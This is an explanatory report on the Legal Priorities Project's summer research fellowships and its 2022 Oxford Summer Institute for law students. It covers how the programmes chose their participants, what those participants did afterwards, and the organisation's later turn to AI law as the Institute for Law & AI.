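# The Legal Priorities Project's summer programmes for law students and young scholars, 2021 to 2023

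## What was the Legal Priorities Project, and why did it train law students?

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was a small research organisation that studied how law can protect future generations. It ran Summer Research Fellowships in 2021 and 2023 and a one-week Summer Institute in Oxford in September 2022, all for law students and early-career scholars. It has since narrowed its work to AI and is now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

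The ideas behind these programmes came more from philosophy and philanthropy than from law. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The main argument for it is that, if humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, so anyone who gives their lives even modest weight, and expects those lives to be worth living, has reason to see human extinction as an enormous loss. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He gave AI one in ten, engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each. John Bliss reports these figures in *Existential Advocacy*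 (2024) with the usual warning that they are highly speculative and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

A person can worry about existential risk without being a longtermist, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. Bliss found that most of the people he studied in and around LPP were unsure or sceptical about "strong" longtermism, the view that the most important thing about our actions today is their effect on the far future.

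Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Its members first focused on global poverty and health, then also on animals, and only later on future generations. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) grew out of this movement. In its annual report for 2022, LPP wrote that it had relied primarily on large grantmakers in the effective altruism community and wanted to depend on them less.

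### From a student group to an organisation

Accounts of when the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) began differ by a year or two, depending on what counts as the beginning. *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, Jonas Schuett's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum of 30 August 2020, traces the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the autumn of 2018. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, a self-description by LPP's successor, LawAI, dates the start to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at the law school and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund. The formal organisation, a US non-profit, dates from 2020.

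When the project launched, Winter led it and held posts at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Martínez was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Schuett at Goethe University Frankfurt, and O'Keefe at the AI company OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Winter still directs LawAI and is now based at the University of Cambridge. O'Keefe is LawAI's director of research.

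By August 2020 the founders had raised two rounds of funding from the donor Ben Delo, taught a seminar at Harvard Law School and run a first summer fellowship for six researchers. LPP was therefore training people before it publicly announced itself. The founders also talked of setting up a centre at a leading law school in the United States or Britain within two years.

### How LPP chose what to work on

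LPP wanted to establish a new field, "legal priorities research". Its launch post divided the field into "meta-level" research on which problems legal scholars ought to study, and "object-level" legal research on those problems. LPP's distinctive claim was that legal scholars neglect meta-level research. Winter, Schuett and colleagues argued for this claim in *Legal Priorities Research: A Research Agenda*, which LPP published in January 2021. The agenda's focus areas were AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and research about research itself. Space governance and animal law were left for further exploration.

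The procedure for choosing is easiest to see against the usual way lawyers come to a cause. They have a political conviction, or a personal tie to the people affected, or a community asks them for help. LPP's members tried to begin without a favoured cause and to consider, at least in principle, any problem in the world. They first discussed what they were ultimately trying to achieve, such as more well-being or less suffering. Then they compared causes by three criteria:

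- Importance: how many people does the problem affect, and how badly?
- Neglect: how little attention does it get already? The more people are at work on a problem, the less one more lawyer is likely to add.
- Tractability: can anyone feasibly reduce the problem, at an acceptable cost?

When Bliss began observing LPP, engineered pandemics rated well on importance, neglectedness and tractability. A pathogen that someone had designed or altered could kill on an immense scale, now and for generations. Governments were paying the danger little attention, and litigation looked like a workable tool against unsafe laboratory practices. The team also rated AI as highly important and neglected, but thought it less tractable. AI moved up LPP's list when new openings for legal and political action appeared. When a reader of the launch post asked why nuclear war was missing, LPP answered that it was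 considering the subject but that nuclear security might be less neglected than its other areas.

Members reached these ratings through long discussions, including a three-day retreat that Bliss attended, not by measurement. People with different hunches about what courts will do could follow the same procedure and reach different ratings, but the procedure at least requires them to state which hunch they are relying on.

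Once LPP had a cause, it worked backwards from the goal to the legal tools. In an internal document that Bliss saw, LPP set its top goal as a world in which humanity's long-term potential is safe, but acknowledged that this was far too vague to guide decisions. So LPP asked what would have to happen first. In one chain, policymakers had to come to know and value research on existential risk. For that, LPP needed relationships with policymakers and people from its own circle in policy careers, which in turn required ties to organisations already doing policy work. At each step, members also asked what would happen if LPP did nothing. Before commenting on a planned United Nations declaration on future generations, for instance, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time.

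Careers were therefore part of the plan. A legal organisation that reasons this way may decide that it is useful to help lawyers into the right jobs, as well as to produce lawsuits and articles.

### Too few people to hire

There were few such lawyers. Bliss describes LPP as the only legal organisation in the world focused on existential risk, and the effective altruism movement had not been steering lawyers towards the subject. One of his interviewees summed up the movement's older attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless". Law students in the movement had been told to take well-paid jobs and give the money away.

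Even so, LPP did not recruit widely at first. A reader commenting on the launch post suggested that it seek volunteers among new law graduates whose start dates at big American firms had been delayed by the pandemic. LPP replied that it was wary of growing too fast and wanted a solid body of work first.

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) called hiring senior legal researchers its main bottleneck. In early 2022 it advertised one visiting and three permanent posts for senior researchers and received 79 applications, 38 of them from full, associate or assistant professors or their equivalents abroad. It made one offer and hired Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance. LPP explained that most applicants, however well qualified, were still very new to its priorities.

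LPP attracted plenty of accomplished legal scholars, but too few who already knew longtermism or existential risk. That shortage came partly from its own requirements. Another employer might have hired a good administrative lawyer and taught them the rest on the job. LPP did some of that teaching earlier, in its summer programmes. Maas, for example, had been a summer fellow in 2021, according to the Legal Priorities Project's *Highlights from LPP's field-building efforts* (2023). His doctoral thesis was also on AI governance, though, so the fellowship alone does not explain the hire.

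LPP began its fellowships because it wanted to found a field, which takes more people than one organisation employs. It had already run two by the time of the failed search, which gave it a practical reason to continue.

The programmes served different groups, so "training law students" describes them only loosely. The Summer Research Fellowship was for people who could already do research, mainly graduate students, doctoral candidates and postdocs, though undergraduates near the end of a five-year law degree were also eligible. Fellows spent roughly two to three months on a legal research project with support from LPP's researchers. The Summer Institute was a week of talks, debates and workshops for newcomers, both law and policy students and people starting their careers. Participants were not expected to write a paper. LPP had little staff time for either programme. In 2022 its whole team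 came to about six full-time posts, including 1.1 for field-building, which means work to increase the number and skill of people in a field.

### A study from close up

Most of the evidence about LPP comes from LPP itself. The main exception is Bliss's article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, the first empirical study of lawyers who work on existential risk. Bliss teaches law at the University of Denver, which paid for the research. For five months in 2021 and 2022 he joined LPP as an ethnographer and took notes on how its members worked and dealt with one another. He sat in on 59 online meetings and read internal documents. Over three years he also held 53 interviews with LPP's staff and affiliates, summer research fellows, and advocates at other organisations. He quotes almost all of them anonymously, so a reader can seldom tell a fellow's remark from a director's. He asked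 how these advocates choose their goals and whom they answer to, and did not try to measure what the fellowships achieved.

Bliss writes that he went from observing the field's strategy discussions to actively participating in them, that he kept attending LPP's meetings after the ethnography ended, and that he broadly agrees that existential risk matters. He presented early findings to the team, invited participants to comment on a draft, and acknowledges that his good relations with them probably colour some of his interpretations. LPP's annual report says he spent a year in residence as a senior research fellow, and it lists the article among LPP's own academic papers. His account is good evidence of how LPP's people reasoned, but much less useful for judging whether they were right.

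Bliss also asks how many people a movement like this should try to bring in, which bears directly on the summer programmes. Scholars of social-change lawyering mostly favour a broad movement. They argue that lawyers do better as part of one, because visible public demand encourages judges and legislators to act and softens the backlash when they do. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, reached a similar view about existential risk and recommended organised protest. The advocates in Bliss's study tended to resist this idea. They feared that a mass movement would politicise the issue and spoil their way of working, which depends on admitting uncertainty, inviting dissent and keeping group loyalty weak. A mass movement tends to need confidence, strong feeling and a shared identity instead. Bliss leaves the question to further research, though he wants a more diverse community and a core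 of people who keep to the method as it grows. In practice, LPP's summer programmes look like the narrow option, because they picked small groups from large fields of applicants.

Harsher critics say that none of these lawyers should be spending their time this way. They argue that the existential risk movement draws attention away from existing injustice and suffering and towards the techno-utopian fantasies of billionaires. The criticism intensified in late 2022 with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and major donor to the cause who was later convicted of fraud.

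The advocates replied that an existential catastrophe would kill or harm people now living, and that much of the work against it also guards against smaller, likelier disasters, which would hit the poor hardest. Some saw their work as continuous with civil rights, since unborn people have no vote or voice, and one interviewee spoke of treating everyone as equal "not just in space, but also in time". Bliss dismisses the press criticism as shallow and inaccurate, but allows that a community so disproportionately white, male and elite-educated may be slower to appreciate present suffering. He also reports on an eleven-week course for about sixty law students in Nairobi, led by an LPP member from Kenya. Some of the students at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" beside poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, in the organiser's own survey, they rated people of the far future as the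 group most deserving of concern, which shows that the course persuaded them but not that their first reaction was mistaken.

The reply about people now living is the most robust of these, because it doesn't depend on any premise about the unborn. But it doesn't settle whether a young lawyer does more good for the living by working on laboratory safety than by defending tenants, which depends on probabilities nobody knows well. Some of the advocates took this concern seriously, and reminded one another that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child from a preventable death. By that standard, LPP's summer programmes were worth running only if they changed what the participants went on to do.

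## What did the 2021 research fellows do, and what came of it?

LPP ran its Summer Research Fellowship twice before 2023. The 2020 fellowship, for six people, was in effect a trial, held before LPP's public launch. In 2021 LPP took fifteen fellows from ten countries and four continents, and each worked for eight to ten weeks on a legal research project under a more senior researcher. The applicant figures below come from LPP's March 2023 overview of its field-building, and the admission rates are calculated from them.

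| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 72 | 148 |
| Fellows | 6 | 15 |
| Admission rate | 8.3% | 10.1% |
| Applicants from the world's top 20 law schools | 63% | 24% |
| Applicants from the top 5 | 39% | 13% |

The fellowship was about equally hard to get into in both years, with one place for every twelve applicants in 2020 and one for every ten in 2021. All of the growth in applications came from outside the top-20 law schools. The number of applicants from those schools fell from about 45 to about 36, while the number from everywhere else rose from roughly 27 to 112. LPP does not explain the change. Perhaps people heard about the 2020 fellowship mostly through the founders' contacts at places like Harvard, and strangers could find it only once LPP had launched.

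### How the summer worked

LPP encouraged applicants to propose a research topic, and most fellows spent the summer on the one they had proposed. The fellows also organised weekly discussion groups on AI, biological risk, institutional design, space governance and research about research, all subjects from LPP's research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*. Staff and fellows held sessions on research methods and time-saving software, and senior researchers answered questions about longtermism and how to choose legal problems. An adviser from 80,000 Hours, a charity that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on careers that do good, gave a workshop on career planning. LPP also explained its theory of change, its account of how it expected its activities to lead to the results it wanted.

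Right after the summer, LPP surveyed the fellows anonymously. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.5 for being glad they had taken part. They also rated parts of the programme on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable), and LPP published five of the averages:

- theory-of-change session: 1.67
- "Legal Priorities Lab" talks: 1.67
- individual calls with LPP's researchers: 1.63
- closing event: 1.60
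- individual calls between fellows: 1.55

There were so few fellows that the gaps between these scores mean very little. LPP does not report how many answered, but if they answered in whole numbers, the 1.55 can only have come from eleven people and the 1.63 from eight. The high score for the theory-of-change session is a little surprising, because LPP was still working the subject out. Its staff went on debating it for several months in 2022, and LPP admitted in its annual report that the debate sometimes left staff unsure how their own goals fitted the organisation's.

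In their written comments, fellows praised the freedom they had, the generous stipend and the lack of hierarchy. One wanted more community-building among the fellows. Another had felt tied to the field of their doctorate and now saw other possible careers, and a third was thinking of designing a university module on legal priorities. The six fellows of 2020 may have been even happier. They gave 6.8 out of 7 for enjoyment and 7 out of 7 for whether they would recommend the fellowship to an interested peer, but the questions and scales differ too much to compare the two years reliably.

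This shows that the fellows liked the fellowship, but it's weak evidence of anything more. They had just finished a paid summer on a subject they had picked themselves, and LPP chose which comments to publish. Bliss's interviews with fellows don't provide stronger evidence. What became of the projects and the fellows is a better guide.

### From question to result

According to LawAI, José Villalobos began by studying the limits of collective decision-making about existential risks, but during his fellowship he turned to whether impact litigation could reduce such risks. Impact litigation means bringing court cases to advance a social cause and not just to win for one client. LPP hired him, and in 2022 he finished an internal report on the subject.

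His work informed an LPP project on using lawsuits to reduce biological risks. When LPP advertised for experts to interview, it cited climate litigation as a proof of concept. The cumulative number of climate cases worldwide had doubled in six years, and 58% of those outside the United States had ended in favour of climate goals. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because climate claimants can often point to damage already under way and to targets their governments have adopted, while someone asking a court to stop an unsafe experiment must base the case on a disaster that has not happened.

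Laurens Prins, LPP's head of legal strategies, took the biological work further. He helped draw up a list of risk factors, ten intermediate objectives and the actors who would have to be involved, based on interviews with experts. Experts in science, public health, pharmaceuticals, law, policy and grantmaking then ranked them in a survey. Prins was still writing up the results in early 2023. LPP's annual report mentions no resulting lawsuit, so the visible results of Villalobos's summer are a line of research at LPP and Villalobos's own career.

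Matthijs Maas worked on strategy for governing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. People who wanted such AI to turn out well disagreed about what to do first, often because they made different assumptions about the technology and about governments. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) set out to distinguish fifteen positions. These included backing a single trusted developer in the race, building the technology jointly, writing rules for today's AI that set good precedents, and making sure that nobody builds transformative AI. The fifteenth was a placeholder for any positions he had missed. For each position, he planned to lay out its assumptions, its idea of success, historical parallels and counter-examples, and recommended actions.

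A reader who identified with ten of the fifteen objected that people should do more or less all of these things. Maas tentatively agreed that a mixture makes sense while so much is uncertain, but he pointed out that some of the strategies interfere with each other. If one group talks openly to policymakers about human-level AI, it can undermine the work of another group that thinks such talk is unwise. This is a good answer, and it shows that the labels were useful for seeing where strategies conflict.

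The series stopped after its second post. Maas told a reader that he would continue it as a long report, and in 2023 LPP was planning a handbook of fifteen approaches, with supporting reviews of definitions and existing research. Those reviews appeared. It is hard to judge how much of this work is due to the fellowship. Maas thanked the fellowship by name, but he also thanked a team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and he had been discussing the subject with colleagues for more than two years.

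Daniel Bertram chose to study legal frameworks for extreme climate change. Climate was not among the focus areas in LPP's 2021 agenda, but LPP decided to add his work as a new chapter. In spring 2023, LPP still described the chapter as forthcoming and was moving its attention to AI.

Marta Kartawik came to the fellowship from European competition law. According to her profile at the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank, she had worked on digital cases at the European Commission's competition department. For LPP, she explored models for the economic regulation of AI. She asked what role competition agencies should play and whether regulation needs a theory that applies above the level of individual states. LPP reports no publication from the project.

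Colin Bradley had the most conventional academic success, on subjects far from AI. In *Solidarity, Legitimacy, and the Janus Double Bind*, published in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, the journal's online companion, Bradley (2022) criticised the US Supreme Court's decision in *Janus v. AFSCME*. Bradley argued that the Court let one worker's plea of conscience undermine the public-sector labour systems of more than twenty states, and failed to see that the state has a compelling interest in labour organising. The *Stanford Law Review* accepted a second fellowship project, on whether the US constitution requires states to draw electoral districts by total population, including children and other residents who cannot vote.

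On a generous reading, the second article connects to LPP's interest in people without a vote. The first is harder to connect to the long-term future, except through the general health of democratic institutions. A law faculty would celebrate both articles, but their value to an organisation trying to prevent catastrophes is much less clear.

Piotr Bystranowski kept working with LPP after the summer, on experiments with Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter. They planned to give groups of real judges the same cases about catastrophic risk but different laws to apply, then compare their decisions. The comparison would show which wording makes judges act against a danger, and how ready they are to intervene against a government. The design suits the problem well because legal scholars usually argue about such questions from past cases, and very few of those concern catastrophes. The studies were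 still in progress in 2023.

### Where the fellows went

Two of the fifteen fellows, Maas and Villalobos, joined LPP as full-time researchers. They made up half of the four 2022 hires named in LPP's annual report. LPP struggled to find researchers who already knew its subject, and the fellowship gave it time to assess potential hires.

Both still work in the field. LawAI lists Maas as a senior research fellow. Oxford University Press published his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in 2025, but it grew out of his doctoral thesis, not his fellowship. Villalobos now leads work on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute describes his main task as building a new international regime for AI. He also remains a research affiliate of LawAI.

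Amal Sethi, of the University of Hamburg, came across longtermism during the 2021 fellowship and, according to LPP, got the idea for a conference from it. Sethi and LPP held the Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law in Hamburg in June 2022, which LPP calls the first conference on the subject. Sixty-seven researchers applied, including 25 professors of various ranks, and LPP admitted 29. The participants discussed legal strategies for pandemics, AI and other long-term problems, and *Verfassungsblog*, an academic forum on constitutional law, published a selection of their contributions.

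Participants gave the forum 8.9 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. Eight months later, LPP asked them how it had helped. One group had used the feedback to improve a paper on human rights and AI safety, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* then accepted. Another participant had turned two blog posts into full papers. A doctoral student had worked some of the ideas into the introduction, some chapters and the footnotes of a nearly finished thesis. LPP thought the forum might have been too broad and considered holding narrower events, for example on the legal regulation of catastrophic risks from large language models.

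The smaller 2020 fellowship also led to lasting connections. Two of its fellows, Cecil Abungu and Lisa Forsberg, became research affiliates of LPP. Abungu also won grants for further work on longtermism and started the ILINA Fellowship in Nairobi for students in Africa.

Of the five initiatives that LPP's annual report lists as begun by "former staff and participants", only ILINA and the Hamburg forum are clearly the work of former research fellows. Renan Araújo, who started Condor Camp in Cusco, Peru, was a former member of staff. Claudette Salinas started a fellowship in Mexico City and Janna Tay started a working group on law and AI, but LPP does not connect either initiative with the research fellowship.

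LPP's overview of March 2023 puts Alasdair Phillips-Robins in the 2020 group of fellows, but its annual report two months later dates the fellowship to 2021, and nothing else LPP published at the time settles which is right. The fellowship project looked at ways to represent future generations in American democracy. It later inspired an essay by Phillips-Robins on how US agencies should deal with catastrophic risk, which won first prize in LPP's 2022 writing competition on cost-benefit analysis. Although the winner was a former fellow, LPP had anonymised the entries and its staff did not judge them. The jury included law professors from Harvard and the University of Illinois and a retired senior economist from the White House office that reviews regulations.

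LPP chose these examples, and it published no comparable account of the other fellows or of the 133 people it turned down in 2021, some of whom presumably went into similar work anyway. Sethi's conference and Villalobos's change of question are the most convincing cases of influence, because each followed from something that happened during the summer. Maas and Kartawik were already working on topics close to their fellowship projects when they arrived.

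### Why LPP took over the choice of topics

After 2021, LPP decided that future fellows would choose from a list of topics drawn up by its staff and partner organisations. LPP said this would make the relevant decision-makers more likely to use the research. It also planned to take only five to ten fellows, all already familiar with longtermism, so that staff could supervise them and work with them more closely. The 2023 fellowship was the first to use such a list.

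The results from 2021 make the decision easy to understand. LPP itself was the main user of the fellows' work, taking up Villalobos's litigation research and Bertram's chapter. LPP names no legislator, regulator or court that acted on a fellow's paper. A scholar working alone for ten weeks can easily write something sound that nobody in government has asked for. During 2022 LPP's staff also talked more with policymakers, and found that this helped them see which research would be useful.

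The change had drawbacks. Fellows had valued their freedom, and someone who brings their own question may know things about it that LPP does not. A list would probably have excluded Bradley's article on labour law, though that loss would have mattered little to LPP. It might also have excluded Bertram's work on climate, or kept Villalobos on the question he started with. LPP was assuming that its staff and partners could pick useful questions more reliably than applicants could. That seems likely for research meant to inform a particular decision, but much less certain for finding problems that LPP had not yet thought of.

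## What happened at the 2022 Summer Institute in Oxford?

In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) added the Summer Institute to reach a larger audience than its research fellowship could, and one with less exposure to its ideas. LPP based the format partly on its earlier events and partly on a survey by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that funds effective altruism projects. LPP interpreted the survey as showing that meeting in person strongly increases engagement.

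Open Philanthropy ran the survey in autumn 2020. It invited people it expected to do an unusual amount of good in their careers, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, and 217 responded. Respondents named the few biggest influences on them, and Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, reports that roughly 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to particular people they had dealt with directly, 15% to books, blog posts and other content, and 10% to local groups and discussion platforms. Rose's summary of the main findings doesn't specifically cover in-person events. The 30% for personal contact comes closest to supporting LPP's reading, but it could reflect good mentors as easily as week-long courses. LPP may have seen stronger evidence in the fuller version of the results, which Open Philanthropy offered to share privately.

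Rose also cautions that the survey mainly covered success stories and revealed very little about people who drifted away or never got started. Elsewhere in the survey, Open Philanthropy asked respondents which of several hypothetical programmes would have been very useful to them. One was a summer programme to deepen the engagement of university students who were already somewhat engaged. LPP wanted its institute to engage newcomers, who might react quite differently.

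### The offer

The institute ran from 3 to 8 September 2022. LPP had room for 40 people and covered participants' travel, food and lodging. It also paid each participant $2,500, on condition that they attended the whole programme and then completed an evaluation taking no more than half an hour. If all 35 participants collected the money, the stipends came to $87,500, about 8% of LPP's spending that year. Some advocates in LPP's circle used a figure of $5,000 to save a child's life, and at that rate the stipend money could have saved about seventeen children.

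According to the Legal Priorities Project's *Deadline Extended* (2022), law students could apply at any level from a first degree to a doctorate. So could people who had received a law degree between May 2020 and June 2022 and were working in the profession, for instance as clerks or trainees. LPP would also consider students of public policy and other subjects if they knew something about relevant law or policy.

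Applicants could come from any country and needed no previous experience with longtermism or effective altruism. LPP planned an international programme and hoped to organise something focused on the United States later. LPP kept the application short, urged people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway, and expected to accept "many people with limited prior experience" if they showed interest and potential.

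### A week on several kinds of catastrophe

LPP planned to have people from government, universities, legal practice, philanthropy and the courts lead the sessions. Participants would discuss the ethical and factual claims behind LPP's priorities rather than take the priorities as given. They would also get practical career advice and meet possible employers.

LPP later named six of the sessions, in its overview of its programmes and its annual report:

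- **AI:** Cecil Abungu, the former fellow who founded ILINA, gave a talk on longtermist AI governance research from a Global South perspective.
- **AI:** Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge held a panel on AI governance.
- **Climate:** Goodwin Gibbins, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke on catastrophic climate change.
- **Biological risk:** Laurens Prins of LPP spoke on developing a litigation strategy to limit catastrophic risks from biology.
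- **International law:** José Villalobos explained how LPP decided which international law projects to take on.
- **Careers:** An adviser from 80,000 Hours ran a planning workshop.

Two of these six sessions were about AI, more than on any other subject. LPP listed only highlights and staff talks, so the full timetable may have had a different balance. Even so, the institute clearly wasn't a course on AI law, since it also covered climate change and pandemics.

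Prins and Villalobos spoke about LPP's own choices, some of which it was still making. In international law, for instance, LPP had many options. Villalobos, Matthijs Maas and Christoph Winter were preparing a paper arguing that states already have a legal duty to reduce existential risk. LPP also did research for a British bill on the well-being of future generations and for the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, whose drafters were gathering states' existing obligations, from early-warning systems to the reduction of nuclear and biological dangers, into a single document.

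For people new to this way of choosing legal work, watching LPP choose was probably more useful than being given a finished doctrine. But LPP had meant to publish an updated research agenda before the institute. It postponed the update repeatedly, which put the people writing it under some stress, and still had not published it when the participants arrived.

### Who applied, and who took part

The institute attracted 473 applicants, more than three times as many as the 2021 fellowship. Almost half were undergraduates.

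| Level of study | Applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 227 | 48% |
| Master's | 131 | 28% |
| Doctorate (PhD or JSD) | 65 | 14% |
| JD | 29 | 6% |
| Other | 21 | 4% |

The pool included only 29 students taking the JD, the standard American law degree, so the institute seems to have drawn few Americans. This isn't very surprising, since LPP had advertised an international programme and most American law schools are already teaching in early September.

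LPP also reported that 200 applicants came from the world's top 20 law schools, including 113 from the top five. Of those 113, 94 were at Oxford, where the institute took place, and 19 were at the other four schools. Oxford was also one of the effective altruism movement's strongest centres. In Rose's survey, the student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received between 40% and 55% of all the credit that respondents gave to local groups. The top-five figure therefore mainly reflects how well LPP could recruit in Oxford, and is weak evidence of its appeal at elite law schools elsewhere.

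Thirty-five people from 18 countries and five continents took part, about one in fourteen of those who applied. This made the introductory course harder to get into than the 2021 research fellowship. LPP had the money to invite more people, but not enough staff or a large enough venue.

LPP also reported how familiar people were with longtermism, which is the measure most relevant to the institute's purpose. The last column is calculated from LPP's numbers.

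| Previous exposure to longtermism | Applicants | Participants | Share of applicants who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or very little | 402 | 14 | 3.5% |
| More | 71 | 21 | 29.6% |

Applicants who already knew something about longtermism were more than eight times as likely to attend the institute as those who didn't. Fourteen of the 35 participants were new to the subject, whereas choosing applicants at random would have produced about thirty newcomers on average.

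LPP does not explain the gap. Its selectors may have preferred applicants who knew the subject. They may instead have judged every application on its merits, and applicants who had read about longtermism may have written better answers about what interested them in the programme, or perhaps were further along in their studies. The figures count participants, not offers, so it is even possible that newcomers turned down places more often. Only a deliberate preference for applicants who knew the subject would conflict with LPP's invitation to beginners.

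LPP set up the institute for people with less exposure but gave 60% of the places to people with more. There is a reasonable case for this, since LPP had promised sessions for every level and newcomers can learn a lot from students who have already thought about the arguments. LPP was also short of lawyers who knew its subject well enough to be hired. A week might be enough to prepare someone who already knew part of the subject to work there, while a complete beginner would need much longer.

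People who already read about longtermism, however, are more likely to find their way into this work without LPP's help. Choosing them makes good outcomes more likely but harder to credit to the institute. LPP created a course for beginners but mostly helped people who were already interested, much as in the student programme Open Philanthropy had imagined.

### What participants reported

Asked straight after the week how likely they were to recommend the institute to a colleague with similar interests, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10. They answered anonymously, and most of them probably responded, since the stipend depended on submitting an evaluation. The score is good evidence that they enjoyed the week and thought it worthwhile. It is not much use for comparing programmes, because LPP's Hamburg forum, a very different event, had scored almost as high three months earlier.

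Many of the written comments were about the other people there. One participant had met a group from the Global South who now wanted to work together to bring their perspectives into global discussions. Another valued introductions to people working on biosecurity. One was approaching people at AI safety companies to find out where they might fit, and another hoped to do research on democratic and constitutional reform with others from the institute. A participant who had been on course to train at a corporate law firm felt confident enough to look for policy work instead. These were mostly intentions at the end of the week, and participants may not have acted on them.

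Four months later, LPP asked participants what positive outcomes they could trace to the institute, and it published seven answers. One person had declined a job offer from a corporate law firm, was looking for policy work, and had chosen to write a master's dissertation on decision-making in collective action problems. A second had started a fellowship at LPP, and a third had joined a project on biological policy right after the institute. A fourth had found a post as research assistant to a barrister and professor, and now planned postgraduate research in law and technology before going into practice or politics. A fifth had joined an effective altruism fellowship in Mexico and continued existing research on algorithmic discrimination. A sixth had met a handful of people they might work with one day.

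The declined job is the most convincing of these, since people seldom turn down a law firm's salary just to please an organiser. It was also the opposite of what the effective altruism movement used to advise law students to do. But the person was still looking for other work when LPP asked. Whether the decision did any good depends on what they found, and LPP published nothing further about it.

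The remaining answer came from someone who had started a working group on law and AI to explore how lawyers use large language models and the risks of doing so. The founder acknowledged that this was not directly AI safety, but saw it as a way to introduce many lawyers to the subject. The answer is anonymous, but the founder was apparently Janna Tay, whose working group also appears in LPP's annual report.

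Tay is now a research scholar at LawAI, according to Lawfare's author profile, *Janna Tay*. Tay also wrote a LawAI article with Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Winter on how to design AI agents that obey human laws, which the *Fordham Law Review* published. If this is the same Tay who was at the institute, Tay is the clearest example of someone going from the week in Oxford to a career in the field. LPP's account doesn't cover Tay's earlier interest in AI, so the institute may have prompted the move into the field or only supported an existing interest.

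LPP presented the seven answers as a selection and did not say how many people had replied. They show that some participants made real changes and gave the institute part of the credit, but not how common such changes were. Because LPP asked only for positive outcomes, anyone whom the week had put off had little reason to mention it. There is also no way to tell what the same people would have done without the institute. LPP could have got a rough idea by putting similar questions to the strongest of the 438 applicants who did not take part. It later listed among its mistakes having too few staff to follow up more closely with participants or other applicants.

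### Late money, little follow-up and no second year

LPP organised the institute in a hurry. Funding became available only in late April 2022. On 26 May, exactly a hundred days before the opening, Jurczyk (2022) invited applications in *Announcing the Legal Priorities Summer Institute! (Apply by June 17)*. LPP extended the deadline by a week, to 24 June, but still planned to notify successful applicants by 1 July, which left about a week to choose among 473 people. LPP called the deadlines "extremely tight". Its few field-building staff also had to run the Hamburg forum and a writing competition that year.

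The lack of follow-up was probably the more serious fault. LPP had told applicants that after the institute they could join reading groups, apply for career coaching and hear about promising research and jobs. After September, however, it paused its other outreach because it lacked staff. Some contact continued through LPP's Slack network, where participants found further projects to join. But if conversations with particular people matter as much as Rose's respondents thought, the pause came at a bad time, when 35 people had just gone home with new plans and could have used someone to talk to about them.

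LPP still considered the institute a success and expected to invite about 35 people again in 2023. If that went well and it could hire more staff, it expected to take up to about 100 in 2024. However, some of its large funders were giving less, and its head of strategy and community building, Mackenzie Arnold, was on leave for a judicial clerkship.

There is no public record of a second institute in 2023. The Legal Priorities Project's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum up to late that year include a call for research fellows in law and AI, but none for an institute. Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant for that fellowship. There seems to have been no institute in 2024 either, because LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a Summer Institute on Law and AI among three events that LawAI launched in 2025.

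The new institute kept the old format but changed nearly everything else. According to LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI*, the 2025 edition ran for five days in July in northern Virginia, with about 80 people attending. Every listed topic concerned AI, including liability and insurance law, the regulation of computing power and the role of existing institutions. Participants could also present their own papers and ideas in short talks. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner.

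LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* gives an attendance of about 90 for July 2026, close to the size LPP had hoped to reach. LawAI opened both editions to US lawyers, law students and academics. This was the American programme LPP had said in 2022 that it hoped for. Many of the people who came to Oxford from 18 countries would probably not have been eligible.

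## How did the fellowship turn to AI in 2023 and continue at the Institute for Law & AI?

LPP's 2021 fellows proposed most of their own research subjects, which ranged from electoral districts to extreme climate change. In 2023, LPP renamed the programme the Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI and suggested only topics about AI.

### Why LPP changed course

In its annual report of May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) wrote that it now expected transformative AI much sooner than before. It had worked on AI from the start, but admitted that it had not anticipated this shift two and a half years earlier. Because it expected to have less time, LPP planned to write more reports and primers, which it could finish faster than journal articles. It also gave more weight to American law, reasoning that if transformative AI arrived soon, a US company would probably build it.

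LPP's audience of policymakers and legal scholars also took AI more seriously after the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. LPP thought governments might address misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. But it also thought they might recognise how powerful AI is, ignore that danger, and pass bad laws that are hard to undo. Researchers were also starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power, which gave lawyers something specific to work on.

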